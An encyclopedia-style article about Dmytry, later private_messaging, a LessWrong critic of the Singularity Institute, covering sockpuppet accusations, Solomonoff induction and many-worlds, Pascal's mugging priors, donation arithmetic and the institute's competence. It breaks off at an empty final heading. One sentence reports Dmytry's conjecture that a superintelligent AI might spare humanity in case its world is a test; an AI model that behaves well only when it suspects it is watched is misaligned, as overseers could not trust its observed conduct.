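# Dmytry, later private_messaging: a LessWrong critic of the Singularity Institute's case on AI risk

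## The institute, the forum and the two account names

Dmytry and private_messaging were two account names of one pseudonymous user of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning, decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI). Writing mostly in 2012 and 2013, this user attacked the Singularity Institute (SI, or SIAI), a small nonprofit that believed superhuman AI could destroy humanity and that research on making it safe should begin well before anyone could build it. The critic thought that the institute's appeals for money amounted to a bet on tiny odds, that its staff had not shown the ability the work required, and that its account of how an AI pursues goals was confused. The critic also thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder and best-known writer, misapplied the mathematics he recommended to others.

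The institute's aim was Friendly AI, its term for a superhuman AI designed to have goals that are good for humanity. It asked donors to fund work on the theory of such a system, which was closer to mathematics and philosophy than to engineering. *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record kept by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes some of the institute's work shortly after it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's next task was to write up a list of open problems in Friendly AI as fast as he could, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook. Other staff ran workshops, tried out grant writing and looked for technical people to invite. One researcher was extending a result from a November 2012 workshop on how a formal system might assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

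Holden Karnofsky had already written a long critique of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on behalf of GiveWell, the charity evaluator where he was co-executive director. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky counted the concession in the institute's favour.

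LessWrong, where much of this argument took place, was hardly neutral. Yudkowsky had published the Sequences there, a long series of essays on cognitive bias, probability and quantum mechanics, and many regular users had learned their vocabulary from them. How much the forum helped the institute is open to dispute. In the thread *A cynical explanation for why rationalists worry*, a commenter answered the jibe that people who enjoy arguing online had persuaded themselves that it would save the species. The commenter thought most of the institute's people valued such argument mainly for recruitment and fundraising, and occasionally for work on a technical problem in decision theory.

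Users could write posts, which opened a discussion, or comments, which replied to a post or another comment. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and an account's karma was the running total of those votes. An account with very negative karma could still comment but could not start a post.

### From Dmytry to private_messaging, and the JaneQ accusation

The critic's earliest writing appeared under the name Dmytry, and much of it is tentative. In one post, Dmytry offered "a very raw idea" about how an AI might compare possible futures. In another, Dmytry imagined a stranger who demands $1,000 and threatens to torture some number of beings, and asked how the probability of the threat should shrink as the number grows. A third post describes an AI as a real-time algorithm, which has to trade accuracy for speed and so cannot simply maximise a utility function when the problem is open-ended.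 Dmytry also drew a diagram of beliefs about AI risk to show how short the path is from a person's biases to the conclusion, proposed that people test their view of the world by deriving quickly checkable predictions from it, and complained that anything about global warming lost votes on the forum.

The critic was writing as private_messaging by the time of the thread *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, which discussed a blog post by the computer scientist Nick Szabo against causes that rest on very improbable outcomes. The thread came after Karnofsky's critique, which commenters cite in it and which has an update dated September 2012. The change of name was not a secret, and even the commenter who accused the critic of deception in the thread conceded that private_messaging had been "declared" as an alias early on, but called its use questionable.

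The accusation concerned a third account, JaneQ. During an argument over whether the institute could reduce the risk it warned of, a commenter defended an earlier comment in a reply beginning "Ghmm", explaining what "he" had said. Someone asked whether the commenter was speaking of himself in the third person. The accuser then charged Dmytry with using a sockpuppet, a second account posing as a different person, "with the intent to deceive".

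The accuser's evidence was stylistic. The accuser said that "Ghmm" occurred on the site only in comments by Dmytry, private_messaging and JaneQ, and had also noticed "edit: i.e." and "etc etc etc", but thought these less distinctive. As another user remarked with some admiration, scholars of ancient texts use rare words in the same way to tell authors apart. A third user had suspected for a while that the accounts had the same author, but had not found a way to check.

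One commenter agreed that the accounts belonged to one person but guessed that Dmytry had too much negative karma to write a post and had opened a new account only to get round the limit. Another replied that the user gwern was arguing with both accounts at that moment, and that if both were Dmytry, using one to back up the other in the same argument was sockpuppetry. The first commenter conceded the point. Someone else said that a sympathiser could have picked up Dmytry's vocabulary and ideas.

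A short reply, apparently from one of the accused accounts, neither admitted nor denied the charge. The writer said that their comment on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves, was among their best-rated, and called the thread "too weird". The shared interjection is fair evidence of a single author, since few people spell it that way, but this is still an inference from style. Years later, a LessWrong user put the number of sockpuppets at "something like five" and treated the matter as settled.

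### Solomonoff induction

One of the critic's better arguments concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical method of prediction that LessWrong users often invoked. The method, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, starts with a string of data, such as the ones and zeros that encode everything an observer has seen so far. Its hypotheses are the computer programs whose output begins with exactly that string. It predicts what comes next by combining those programs' outputs, giving short programs far more weight than long ones.

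In symbols, a program p that is |p| bits long gets the weight 2^(−|p|). The probability of a data string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

summed over all programs that make a fixed universal computer print x and then, perhaps, more (a program that merely extends another on the list does not count again). The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x). Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so if two programs of 100 and 110 bits both fit the data, the method favours the shorter by 1,024 to 1. This is the complexity prior: before any evidence comes in, a hypothesis that a shorter program can express gets more probability.

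Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually print a given string. Program lengths also depend on the choice of computer, though only up to a fixed number of bits for any two machines. People on LessWrong used it as a standard in arguments, claiming that one theory was simpler than another "by Solomonoff induction" without writing a program for either. Critics there objected that this was not Solomonoff induction.

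### The quarrel over many worlds

Yudkowsky's argument about quantum mechanics was a prominent case. Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wavefunction, which gives every possible configuration a number called an amplitude and changes over time according to an equation. Yet a measurement shows only one result, with a probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude. Collapse interpretations explain this by adding a step at measurement, in which one result occurs at random and the rest of the wavefunction disappears. The many-worlds interpretation leaves that step out, so every result happens in its own branch, along with a version of the experimenter who saw it.

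Yudkowsky held that simplicity favours many worlds. A LessWrong commenter later put the reasoning in terms of programs. Many worlds and collapse theories both have to compute how the wavefunction evolves. A collapse theory must also identify which events are measurements, call a random-number routine and overwrite the wavefunction with the chosen result. The commenter argued that this takes a longer program, whatever the details.

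private_messaging objected that the comparison leaves out part of the job. Solomonoff induction scores a program on whether it prints one observer's data. A program that evolves the wavefunction and stops there has printed every branch at once, and none of the survivors in Solomonoff's scheme may do that. It needs further code to find one observer among the branches and print what that observer sees, and the extra code has a length. Comments on this side of the dispute differ in how much they claim. One declares that the method rules out many worlds without anyone having to choose a computer, because the theory "simply does not provide the right output", though many worlds might exist all the same. Another is content to say that it is unclear whether the shortest program for an observer's experience would be simpler under many worlds than under collapse, "or even distinct".

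The premise is correct, and a later defender of private_messaging, whom the other commenter calls TAG, explained why. If the instructions for picking out the observer's data did not count toward a theory's length, the best theory of everything would be a random-number generator, since a tiny program that prints endless random-looking bits will sooner or later print any given stretch of data. Such a theory explains nothing. The information has moved into the address where the right stretch begins, so the theory's length has to include the address. TAG used the same point against an older reply by the user Will_Sawin, who had argued that many worlds needs only more memory, which Solomonoff induction does not penalize. Solomonoff induction does, however, count the instructions for finding one's own data.

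The premise's effect on the comparison is less clear, because collapse theories need a matching amount of extra information. For 20 measurements, each with two equally likely results, a many-worlds program needs 20 bits to single out one of 1,048,576 branches, and a collapse program needs 20 bits to specify the random results. TAG's opponent in the later thread made this point without the numbers, saying that information about which branch one is in is the same as information about which results occurred. The opponent added that private_messaging had misread the argument if the complaint was that those random bits had been counted only against collapse. Yudkowsky's side counted the code that performs the collapse against collapse theories, but not the random bits.

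Another reply went through the remaining steps. It said that a many-worlds predictor evolves the wavefunction, looks for people in it, translates the physics around them into sense data and weights the results by squared amplitude. A single-world predictor does all of that, then deletes the branches that the chosen observer will never meet again. The writer compared it to a program that models a vast universe but does extra work to erase every photon that flies away for good. A critic answered that single-world theories need not mention observers, because in ordinary quantum evolution the traces of other outcomes disperse into the environment without any added computation. That dispersal does happen, but the other outcomes remain in the wavefunction, so a single-world theory still needs a rule to remove them.

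The claim that Solomonoff induction refutes many worlds therefore fails, because a many-worlds program prints the right data once the selecting code is added. The milder version of the claim holds up better, and it weakens Yudkowsky's argument. Code that follows one observer down one branch, result by result, does much the same work as code that collapses the wavefunction. Once both programs have to print sense data, the saving that made many worlds look simpler may disappear. TAG's opponent, who thought private_messaging wrong, granted that the extra bookkeeping under many worlds might turn out "just as bad" as the extra code under collapse. Nobody in the dispute wrote either program, so the answer rests on judgement.

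The question of how to find an observer inside a model has also come up outside this dispute. In the Szabo thread, a commenter applied it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, which relies on the number of simulated observers there would be. The commenter wrote that if observers are weighted by the length of the code that locates them, a copy buried among countless simulations may need longer code than a single inhabitant of a plain universe, so the number of copies no longer settles the question. The commenter credited the idea to the LessWrong user Wei_Dai and noted that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter had also mentioned it. *The presumptuous philosopher*, a later LessWrong discussion, distinguishes two ways to locate an observer. A program can give the observer's position in space and time, or it can describe the kind of observer, search for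 matches and pick one from the list. Under either method, the result depends on how densely such observers are spread through the universe, because sparse ones take more bits to locate. *Law without law* (2017), a paper on the foundations of physics, starts from the observer. Its single postulate is that universal induction determines the chances of what an observer sees next, and from this it derives the appearance of an external world that follows simple laws. private_messaging interpreted the mathematics soundly in insisting that the method predicts one's own input and not an "objective" something.

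Years later, TAG cited the argument as an example of LessWrong shooting the messenger, and quoted the response it had supposedly received, that private_messaging had "earned a 'Do Not Feed!' tag" through "consistent trolling". TAG conceded that the critic had been "rude and abrupt tonally" but said this did not affect the argument, and reported never having seen a relevant refutation.

The opponent traced the remark to the user wedrifid, who had made it when the sockpuppets were discovered, in a different conversation from the one about quantum mechanics. wedrifid had not much minded private_messaging as a second, trollish account, but objected to the later accounts, which were opened to abuse the voting system. The opponent also found that when private_messaging made the many-worlds argument, several people disagreed politely and gave reasons. Still, the opponent thought the word "troll"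 was defensible, and quoted comments in which private_messaging likened Yudkowsky's advocacy to campaigning against vaccines and called the institute's position "not even wrong". The opponent considered these comments "needlessly confrontational", whether or not they were mistaken.

The opponent cited Karnofsky's critique as proof that LessWrong could take criticism. By then it had a score of +325, and both Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had thanked him for it. TAG countered that the forum treated "the big people" well but could still mistreat the little ones. The example cannot settle which of them was right, because Karnofsky differed from private_messaging in manner as well as standing. He wrote courteously, under his own name and from a single account.

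## Does a huge claimed payoff justify a donation?

In the thought experiment that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a passer-by for $5 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if he does not get it. The passer-by does not believe him. But expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and the stranger can name any number of victims. However improbable his story, some number seems large enough to make refusing worse than paying. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's wager that even a slim chance of infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Yudkowsky thought that paying was plainly a mistake, but it is hard to say why in terms exact enough to build into an AI that maximises expected value.

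The usual threat involves 3^^^3 people, a number written in a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

### Dmytry's answer to the mugger

In *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, Dmytry begins with what a person should believe before any stranger has spoken. Let f(N) be the prior, the probability at that point, that giving $1,000 to a stranger saves exactly N beings. When the stranger asks for $1,000 to save N beings, Bayes' theorem gives

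P(saves N | asks) = f(N) × P(asks | saves N) / P(asks).

No probability exceeds 1, so the request can multiply f(N) by at most 1/P(asks). Dmytry estimates this factor at under 100 for someone at a philosophy event, where people make such threats for fun. If only one person in the world had ever thought of the trick, the factor would be at most a few billion.

The rest depends on f, which Dmytry assumes falls steadily as N grows and has values that sum to 1. These assumptions force N × f(N) toward zero. There are at least N/2 whole numbers between N/2 and N, each with a probability of at least f(N), so their probabilities add up to at least half of N × f(N). Because the whole series has a finite sum, the total probability in this range shrinks to zero as N grows, and N × f(N) must shrink with it. Multiplying by a fixed factor, even a few billion, does not change the limit, so a mugger who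 names a large enough number undermines his own case.

How large that number must be depends on how fast f falls. Suppose the mugger threatens a quadrillion beings (10^15) and the factor is 3 billion. If f is proportional to 1/N², paying saves about two millionths of a being in expectation, so it isn't worthwhile. If f is proportional to 1/(N × (ln N)²), starting at N = 2, it still falls steadily and can sum to 1, but N × f(N) is about 0.0004, and paying $1,000 saves 1.2 million beings in expectation. Under this prior, each payment saves at least one being in expectation until the mugger's number has about 16,000 digits. Dmytry's argument therefore works against a threat to 3^^^3 beings but can fail against threats that are much smaller but still very large.

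Both of these priors favour the mugger, because they assume that paying a stranger always saves somebody. Nearly all the probability should be on N = 0. If the chance of saving anyone were one in a billion, the 1.2 million would fall to about a thousandth of a being. Dmytry thought people's behaviour showed that their f was tiny, since nobody begs strangers to take their money and spare 3^^^3 beings. A commenter replied that perhaps people had never thought of doing so.

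The cap on the factor is also weaker than it looks, because P(asks) is the probability that the stranger names that particular number. Many muggers might say 3^^^3, but hardly any would threaten exactly 482,119,306,557,214 beings. Another commenter pointed out that the chance of hearing an arbitrary number like that is about as small as the claim's prior, so hearing it can raise the claim's probability enormously.

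Dmytry thought any reasonable prior f would also handle a threat to "more than" 3^^^3 beings, but this requires f to have a finite mean, which the 1/N² prior lacks. For a threat to "at least N beings", the expected number saved is the sum of n × f(n) for every n from N upward. If f(n) is proportional to 1/n², each term is proportional to 1/n, and the sum grows without limit wherever it starts. Someone with this prior should give money even to strangers who haven't asked, which Dmytry had offered as a sign of a bad prior. A prior proportional to 1/N³ has a finite mean, and it brings the expected number saved in the quadrillion threat back down to a few millionths of a being.

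One commenter considered this the larger problem. If huge gains and huge losses are both possible, the sum that defines expected value may not converge, and adding its terms in a different order can give a different answer.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) presents a similar sequence as a dialogue. Pascal tells the mugger that his probability of receiving x days of bliss falls as x rises, roughly in proportion to 1/x. That stops the mugger until his boss arrives and promises that 2^x colleagues will each deliver the same x days, which makes the sum diverge. Pascal can switch to a steeper function, but the mugger objects that he has chosen it only to keep his wallet. Hiller and Hasan prefer to reply that refusing also has tiny chances of vast rewards that nobody has mentioned, and that these can offset the mugger's offer. A commenter on Dmytry's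 post had suggested a similar reply, that if money can produce huge numbers of happy minds, there are probably better ways to spend it than on muggers.

### Round numbers

The main objection to Dmytry was that f should not fall steadily. A complexity prior gives 3^^^^3 a relatively high probability because a very short program can print it. Even if that program took 1,000 bits, the number would have a probability of about 1 in 10^301, and 3^^^^3 is far larger than 10^301. Most of its neighbours have no short program and get almost no probability. Dmytry's post mentions this prior in brackets and sets it aside because it does not fall steadily, which assumes the point in dispute. A commenter answered, "Lots of reasonable-seeming things are false," and asked why this one should be true.

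A commenter, apparently Dmytry, gave reasons in replies in the thread. If f rises anywhere, a mugger can sometimes make his story more believable by adding one victim. People also produce round numbers when they make things up. The number of beings who suffer in a real universe would look random, and the shortest way to specify it might be to simulate the universe and count them. When asked whether a business is more likely to sell for $1,000,000,000 or $945,234,567, the commenter asked which amount it is more likely to be worth.

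This is a good reason to distrust round numbers, but it lowers the probability by far too little. The objector described a universe in which somebody builds a computer of unlimited power, simulates a world on it and then threatens its inhabitants with an easily named number of deaths. Each step is unlikely, but their combined probability is still far higher than 1 in 3^^^^3.

The objector offered this scenario in answer to an earlier complaint from Dmytry's side that such informal talk of complexity leaves out the code needed to locate all those beings. private_messaging also demanded that this code be counted in the dispute over many worlds. Picking one being out of N takes about log₂ N bits, so if a being's weight halves with each bit of its address, each has a weight of about 1/N and all N together count about as much as one. This defeats the mugger, but only by reducing how much each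 victim matters, and anyone who thinks that N deaths are N times as bad as one has no reason to accept it.

### When to trust an argument

Dmytry drew the wider lesson that people who turn a vague problem into mathematics can easily make a gross mistake that their intuition had correctly caught. Two other posts develop this lesson. In *On accepting an argument if you have limited computational power*, Dmytry argues that a reader who finds no error in an argument should accept it only if they would have expected to find one had it existed. Mathematical proofs meet this standard because even a machine can check each step.

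The rule is sound and can be stated simply in terms of probability. If a reader catches nine flawed arguments in ten, finding no flaw is good evidence, since a valid argument is ten times as likely as a flawed one to pass. If the reader catches one in ten, a valid argument is only about 1.1 times as likely to pass. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* does fairly well by this standard because its central claims are in symbols, which makes the gap about "at least N" easy to find.

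Dmytry gave the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves several, as an example of a misleading argument. Dmytry argued that such cases are very rare in reality and that people would more often be mistaken about facing one, so most people killed to save others would die in vain. Commenters objected that thought experiments need extreme cases, just as sketching a curve involves checking how it behaves toward infinity.

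One of them suggested asking the mugger for a simulated amoeba before taking seriously his claim to simulate people. Someone, apparently Dmytry, replied that a refusal lowers the probability only by a constant factor. If one superbeing in ten thousand would refuse out of bad temper, the mugger can compensate by adding another arrow to his number. The same writer had taken four days to notice that the number of possible distinct minds, though huge, falls far short of such figures, and so did not trust themselves to catch such errors reliably.

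The second companion post applies the lesson to AI risk. Dmytry drew beliefs as a network through which signals travel at different speeds. Biases affect a person's opinion about AI risk almost at once, and the habit of imagining an AI as a human takes a little longer. A valid estimate depends on so many unknowns that working it out would take nearly as long as building the AI. Until then, only the biases and that habit shape the opinion. Dmytry thought removing known biases does little to help, because what remains may be noise or overcorrection.

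Wei_Dai replied that the idea of delay looked new and promising but needed a simpler and less contentious example. Wei_Dai was still very worried about AI, and only one of the biases Dmytry listed, the influence of fiction, seemed to apply. Wei_Dai had written that the singularity might turn out badly in 1997, well before the institute or LessWrong could have influenced that view. Vernor Vinge's novels had strongly influenced Wei_Dai, who hoped that a dry academic paper with the same ideas would have had the same effect but did not know how to check.

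Dmytry had also argued that a superintelligent AI might spare humanity in case its world was a test. Wei_Dai answered that people would still get a much smaller share of the universe than a Friendly AI would give them.

The reply shows that one careful person's worry did not start with the institute, but not that the worry rested on evidence, and the admission about Vinge tends to support Dmytry. Still, the diagram gives no reason to think the risk is small. Dmytry conceded that fiction can bias people in either direction, and someone who dismisses the danger has used the same fast paths.

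### What the donation has to change

Szabo criticized movements that ask people "to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes" with enormous consequences, calling them Pascal's scams. In a lottery with known odds, a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 billion is worth almost $1 million of effort. Szabo objected to applying the same calculation to these movements because, he argued, their low probabilities usually reflect poor evidence. He confirmed that he had believers in a technological singularity in mind.

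Karnofsky had worked out a version of this complaint in 2011, in GiveWell's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. A restaurant with three five-star reviews is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews say little and most restaurants are ordinary. Karnofsky treated charities in the same way. Suppose that the value of one's possible actions follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that someone estimates the value of an action at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Weighting the prior and the estimate by their precision gives an adjusted value of

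X / (X² + 1).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Past a certain point, a larger claimed payoff results in a lower final estimate.

The result depends on the bell curve, which falls much faster than any of the priors above. Defenders of the institute replied in 2013 that such a prior practically rules out exceptional charities in advance, because it makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10^22 times less likely than an average one. Karnofsky answered that he had never meant to exclude charities that work to prevent human extinction. He wanted them to make a strong case that they would have an effect, not just point out that even a tiny chance of one would be worth a lot.

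The institute's defenders thought they had such a case. In the *[LINK] Nick Szabo* thread, one of them called the comparison "a terrible misrepresentation", because Yudkowsky and his colleagues had rejected Pascalian reasoning and argued that the risk was quite probable. A commenter on the critic's side answered that the institute's work also had to be likely to avert the risk, and that a donation would matter only if the institute succeeded where everyone else would fail. The commenter compared this to a basket in which every good-looking egg is rotten and one rotten-looking egg is fresh.

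In symbols, if V is the value of humanity's survival, a donation is worth

V × [P(survival | donation) − P(survival | no donation)].

A high risk allows this difference to be large but doesn't make it large. The critic's side was right about this, and the defender's answer didn't address it.

It does not follow that the difference is tiny. Another defender noted that nobody had shown Friendly AI to be impossibly hard, and that large consequences alone are not evidence that people cannot influence them. Someone else argued that the institute was the only group paying attention to the problem. The critic's side replied that if the problem was easy, humanity would survive without the institute, and if it was hard, the institute could not solve it. This reply leaves out problems of moderate difficulty that few people have tried to solve.

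The two sides came closest to real numbers in 2013, when they argued over a talk Anna Salamon had given at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference. In her slides, she multiplied four probabilities: that AI will eventually exist (80%), that it would kill us without safeguards (80%), that we manage to build the safeguards (40%) and that current work is the reason we manage (30%). The product is a little over 7%. A commenter speaking for MIRI, the institute's new name, said that 7% was nothing like Pascal's wager and that people start companies with such odds. The commenter also thought 30% was too low, because whoever solved the problem would probably owe something to MIRI.

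The reply was that it is not enough for humanity's survival to owe something to MIRI. For the 7% to apply to a donor's choice, there must be a 30% chance that humanity survives if this organisation gets the money and dies out if it does not. The objection is correct, and the 30% is the weakest number on the slides. MIRI's side also made a fair point that a single dollar given to a large effort, like a single vote, makes a tiny difference, and that this alone does not make the effort Pascalian.

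Salamon had estimated that research on AI risk would save about eight lives per dollar. In 2013 the institute's defenders took $1,000 as the cost of saving a life through international aid. On those figures, a dollar spent on research would save 8,000 times as many lives as a dollar spent on aid, counting only people now alive. To make aid the better choice by changing only the last probability, a critic would have to cut it from 30% to less than about 1 in 27,000. Someone could think the probability is that low for a particular organisation, but they would need evidence about that organisation.

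Philosophers and effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, are still working on the same problem. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) asks how Pascal should allow for his own mistakes about tiny probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers have a 1 in 10^16 chance of being honest, the other half have a 1 in 10^20 chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. Each mugger offers a reward that Pascal estimates is worth one and a half times his wallet. If Pascal thinks he has met the more honest kind, he is probably overrating him, and the offer is really worth about 0.75 wallets. If he thinks he has met the less honest kind, the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets, so he should plan to pay the mugger who seems less honest.

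A larger allowance for error justifies refusing larger offers, but the discount is always finite, so a large enough offer will exceed it. Russell thinks the idea is more useful for charity, where nobody is making up rewards to overcome the discount. Donors who tend to overestimate very small probabilities should plan to discount long shots relative to well-understood work such as handing out mosquito nets.

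One effective altruist has retold the argument about the eggs as a story. God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to rig the flip in exchange for a wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay him, because he almost certainly cannot affect the coin. The writer still thinks an ordinary person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to act on, because most people are about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

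A donation to MIRI now depends on roughly that kind of influence. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus until about 2022, and it has since turned to warning people about the race to build superintelligent AI. A reader of the coin story accepted its logic but added that AI safety work can also make a catastrophe more likely, and that people in the field disagree about which projects do. If so, a donation could increase the risk.

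## Was the institute competent to reduce the risk?

A donation could help only if the people at the institute were able to lower the risk. By the time GiveWell published *Singularity Summit* (2010), readers had asked it several times about the value of giving to the institute. Its writer knew the subject only from two blogs and a conversation with the institute's president. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the institute said it had no immediate plans for more funding. It was still laying the "basic groundwork" for a project to build a Friendly AI. That project might one day cost several million dollars a year.

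Karnofsky published his critique on 11 May 2012 and announced that GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. Part of it concerned AI itself, including his proposal for "tool" AI that would display advice instead of acting on it. In the rest, he asked whether the institute was an organisation worth supporting.

His main complaint was a lack of feedback. The institute and its supporters seemed to believe they had unusual insight into rationality, but had passed up chances to test this by achieving something outsiders would recognise, such as a commercially useful invention. The only goals he could find were basic, like a new website, or vague, like more papers. He had enjoyed the Sequences, but he thought writing good essays about rationality didn't prove the author was rational, just as writing good essays about basketball wouldn't prove the author could play. Staff also seemed to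 spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on the theory of Friendly AI.

Karnofsky doubted that even a far stronger team could succeed. Even if 100 of the world's most capable people checked a formal argument that an AI was Friendly and found no error, he put the chance of disaster from switching the AI on above 90%. He quoted Wei_Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers have proved a scheme secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this plan allowed no trial run.

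He was also troubled by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, equal to 22% of that year's budget.

### What the institute conceded

Muehlhauser had conceded much of this before the critique appeared. In July he wrote in his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that the institute lacked impressive endorsements because it had not tried very hard to get them. He said it had concentrated on building a movement because a research team needed recruits and at least a few million dollars a year. He also said that two former employees had committed the theft, that the institute had won judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly.

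On feedback, Muehlhauser answered that commercial products would distract from the mission and that forecasts about events 30 years away cannot be checked quickly. He then mentioned the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group directed by Nick Bostrom, which worked on similar questions and had many peer-reviewed papers and some major awards. This comparison weakens his case because it suggests that something other than the subject kept the institute from earning outside recognition.

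He also argued that rationality predicts success only weakly, and wrote that inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable way to succeed. He thought the institute's staff were more rational than most people but admitted that they had often overestimated themselves. But if he was right that rationality predicts success only weakly, theirs was also a weak reason to expect them to succeed.

In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and detailed tracking of project costs, and it expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. He thought it was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

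Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that most of the improvements had cost little and came from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. He blamed "a gap in general rationality". When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had asked them for advice before. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the money had kept it running until it found someone who could. A commenter with experience of the Wikimedia Foundation and other charities considered this normal, since volunteers often take years to learn what later looks obvious.

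Another commenter distinguished administrative competence from the ability to do new technical work. One can learn bookkeeping from a book, but no book explains how to do new technical work that matters, and most organisations that attempt it achieve nothing. The reforms were evidence of administrative competence but little evidence that the institute could do such technical work.

### The accounts and the missing tests

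The critic joined the debate with a post asking how many people agreed with Karnofsky. A commenter who addressed the author as "private messaging/Dmytry" thought the question was pointless, comparing it to polling graduate students to settle a dispute between two senior economists. Someone else replied that economists at least have data, and compared the debate to one between primatologists who had thought hard about chimpanzees but never observed any.

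The post also asked why the institute was so sure that it had presented good reasoning badly, when the reasoning itself might have been bad. An honest check would have to allow for closing the institute down. One answer was that writing the arguments out rigorously for hostile readers is such a check, which is true if the writers are prepared to drop a step that fails.

The critic charged that the institute had gone ten years and two million dollars without an accountant. The sum is plausible, since four years at the 2009 budget of $541,080 would exceed it, but the rest of the charge is wrong as stated. At the time of the theft, the institute shared an accountant with two other nonprofits, at a cost of about $33,000 a year, and by 2012 an outside accountant was preparing its tax returns. A narrower criticism would have been accurate, since Muehlhauser acknowledged that the institute had ignored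 its accountant's recommendations. In 2012 it was still looking for a bookkeeper to get its books into a state that could pass an audit. *SIAI Fundraising*, a LessWrong review of its finances, could not determine how it reviewed performance or adjusted pay.

The complaint about tests was more relevant to the institute's purpose. In the Szabo thread, the critic's side suggested proving mathematical theorems as a check on one's own ability. In an earlier post on quickly checkable predictions, Dmytry had asked something similar of everyone, and had urged people to look up the facts to find out whether they are wrong, not only to persuade. A theory about superhuman AI decades away will not yield many quickly checkable predictions, but its authors can still test their judgement on questions that can be settled sooner.

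Such a test counts only if the prediction is made before the result. In a later argument, Yudkowsky pointed to the popularity of his Harry Potter fan fiction as a success that would have sounded absurd in advance. The other person had heard no such claim until the demand was clear, and asked when he had predicted it. Psychologists' tests of bias have a different problem, because good scores mean less for people who have trained to do well on them.

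### Magicians, bomb makers and philosophers

In the Szabo thread, private_messaging and a suspected sockpuppet, JaneQ, argued more broadly that the first people to take money for a cure had always been deluded or dishonest. They cited the Dunning-Kruger effect and said the institute was offering to reduce a risk because its staff were too incompetent to see that they couldn't.

A defender replied that the effect is narrow and disputed, appears only under certain conditions and would not apply to people of even mediocre ability. This correction was fair, but the critic's side did not need the effect, since a group can fail at a hard problem without misjudging its own ability. The defender added that the first group to attack a problem sometimes succeeds, and that several groups often succeed at about the same time. JaneQ answered that the claim had been about the first people to take money,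 not the first to try. JaneQ also said that medicine did more harm than good for most of history, and that the atomic bomb counts as a success at the first attempt only if one ignores the shamans who had tried to destroy their enemies with curses.

The defender called this "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the group of past cases that gives the answer it wants. Dmytry replied that nobody can just choose a narrow class. A person starts in the class of all people, and joins the class of people with an IQ above 150 only by passing a test that few people outside that class would pass by luck. He argued that the institute likewise belonged with everyone who makes grand promises until it did something that most of them could not.

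The critic's side was right that achievements should change the estimate of whether a group will deliver, but the estimate also depends on the class of groups one starts from. If one in a thousand groups with grand promises delivers, and a certain achievement is 50 times as common among those that deliver as among the rest, a group with that achievement still has only about a 5% chance of delivering. If the proper starting class is instead trained researchers, and one team in ten delivers, the same achievement raises the chance to about 85%. Calling the institute's staff magicians does not settle which class to start from.

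The defender also accused the critic's side of imitating C. S. Lewis, who argued that Jesus must have been a liar, a madman or God. An organisation, the defender objected, could fall between saviours and fools. The critic's side replied that the institute had itself ruled out the middle ground by claiming to be more rational than other people and to have better methods than science. This is a reason to distrust the institute's claims about itself, but people who overrate themselves can still do useful work.

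They also clashed over what it meant that so few others were working on the problem. The critic's side took this as evidence against the cause, but added that if other groups did exist, the institute was probably unnecessary. The defender objected that a fact and its opposite cannot both count against the same conclusion. In probability, this is correct. If A is the existence of other groups and H is the claim that the cause is worthwhile, then

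P(H) = P(A) × P(H | A) + P(not A) × P(H | not A).

P(H) lies between the two conditional probabilities, so if one is lower than P(H), the other must be higher. The critic's side answered that "alternatives" had meant both everyone who could have worked on AI risk but chose not to and other groups doing the institute's kind of work. This answer partly works. Neglect by experts may suggest that a problem is not yet worth attacking, and one more donation can change less in a crowded field. But an early donation can change the most when a problem is neglected, if the problem is real.

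Karnofsky did not think the institute deserved support just because it was the only group working on the problem. He advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money in a fund reserved for reducing them and wait. Muehlhauser replied that reforming the institute would probably be easier than starting a new one, because it already had donors, attention and experience with a cause that resembles science fiction and has few potential recruits.

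### Six guesses in a row

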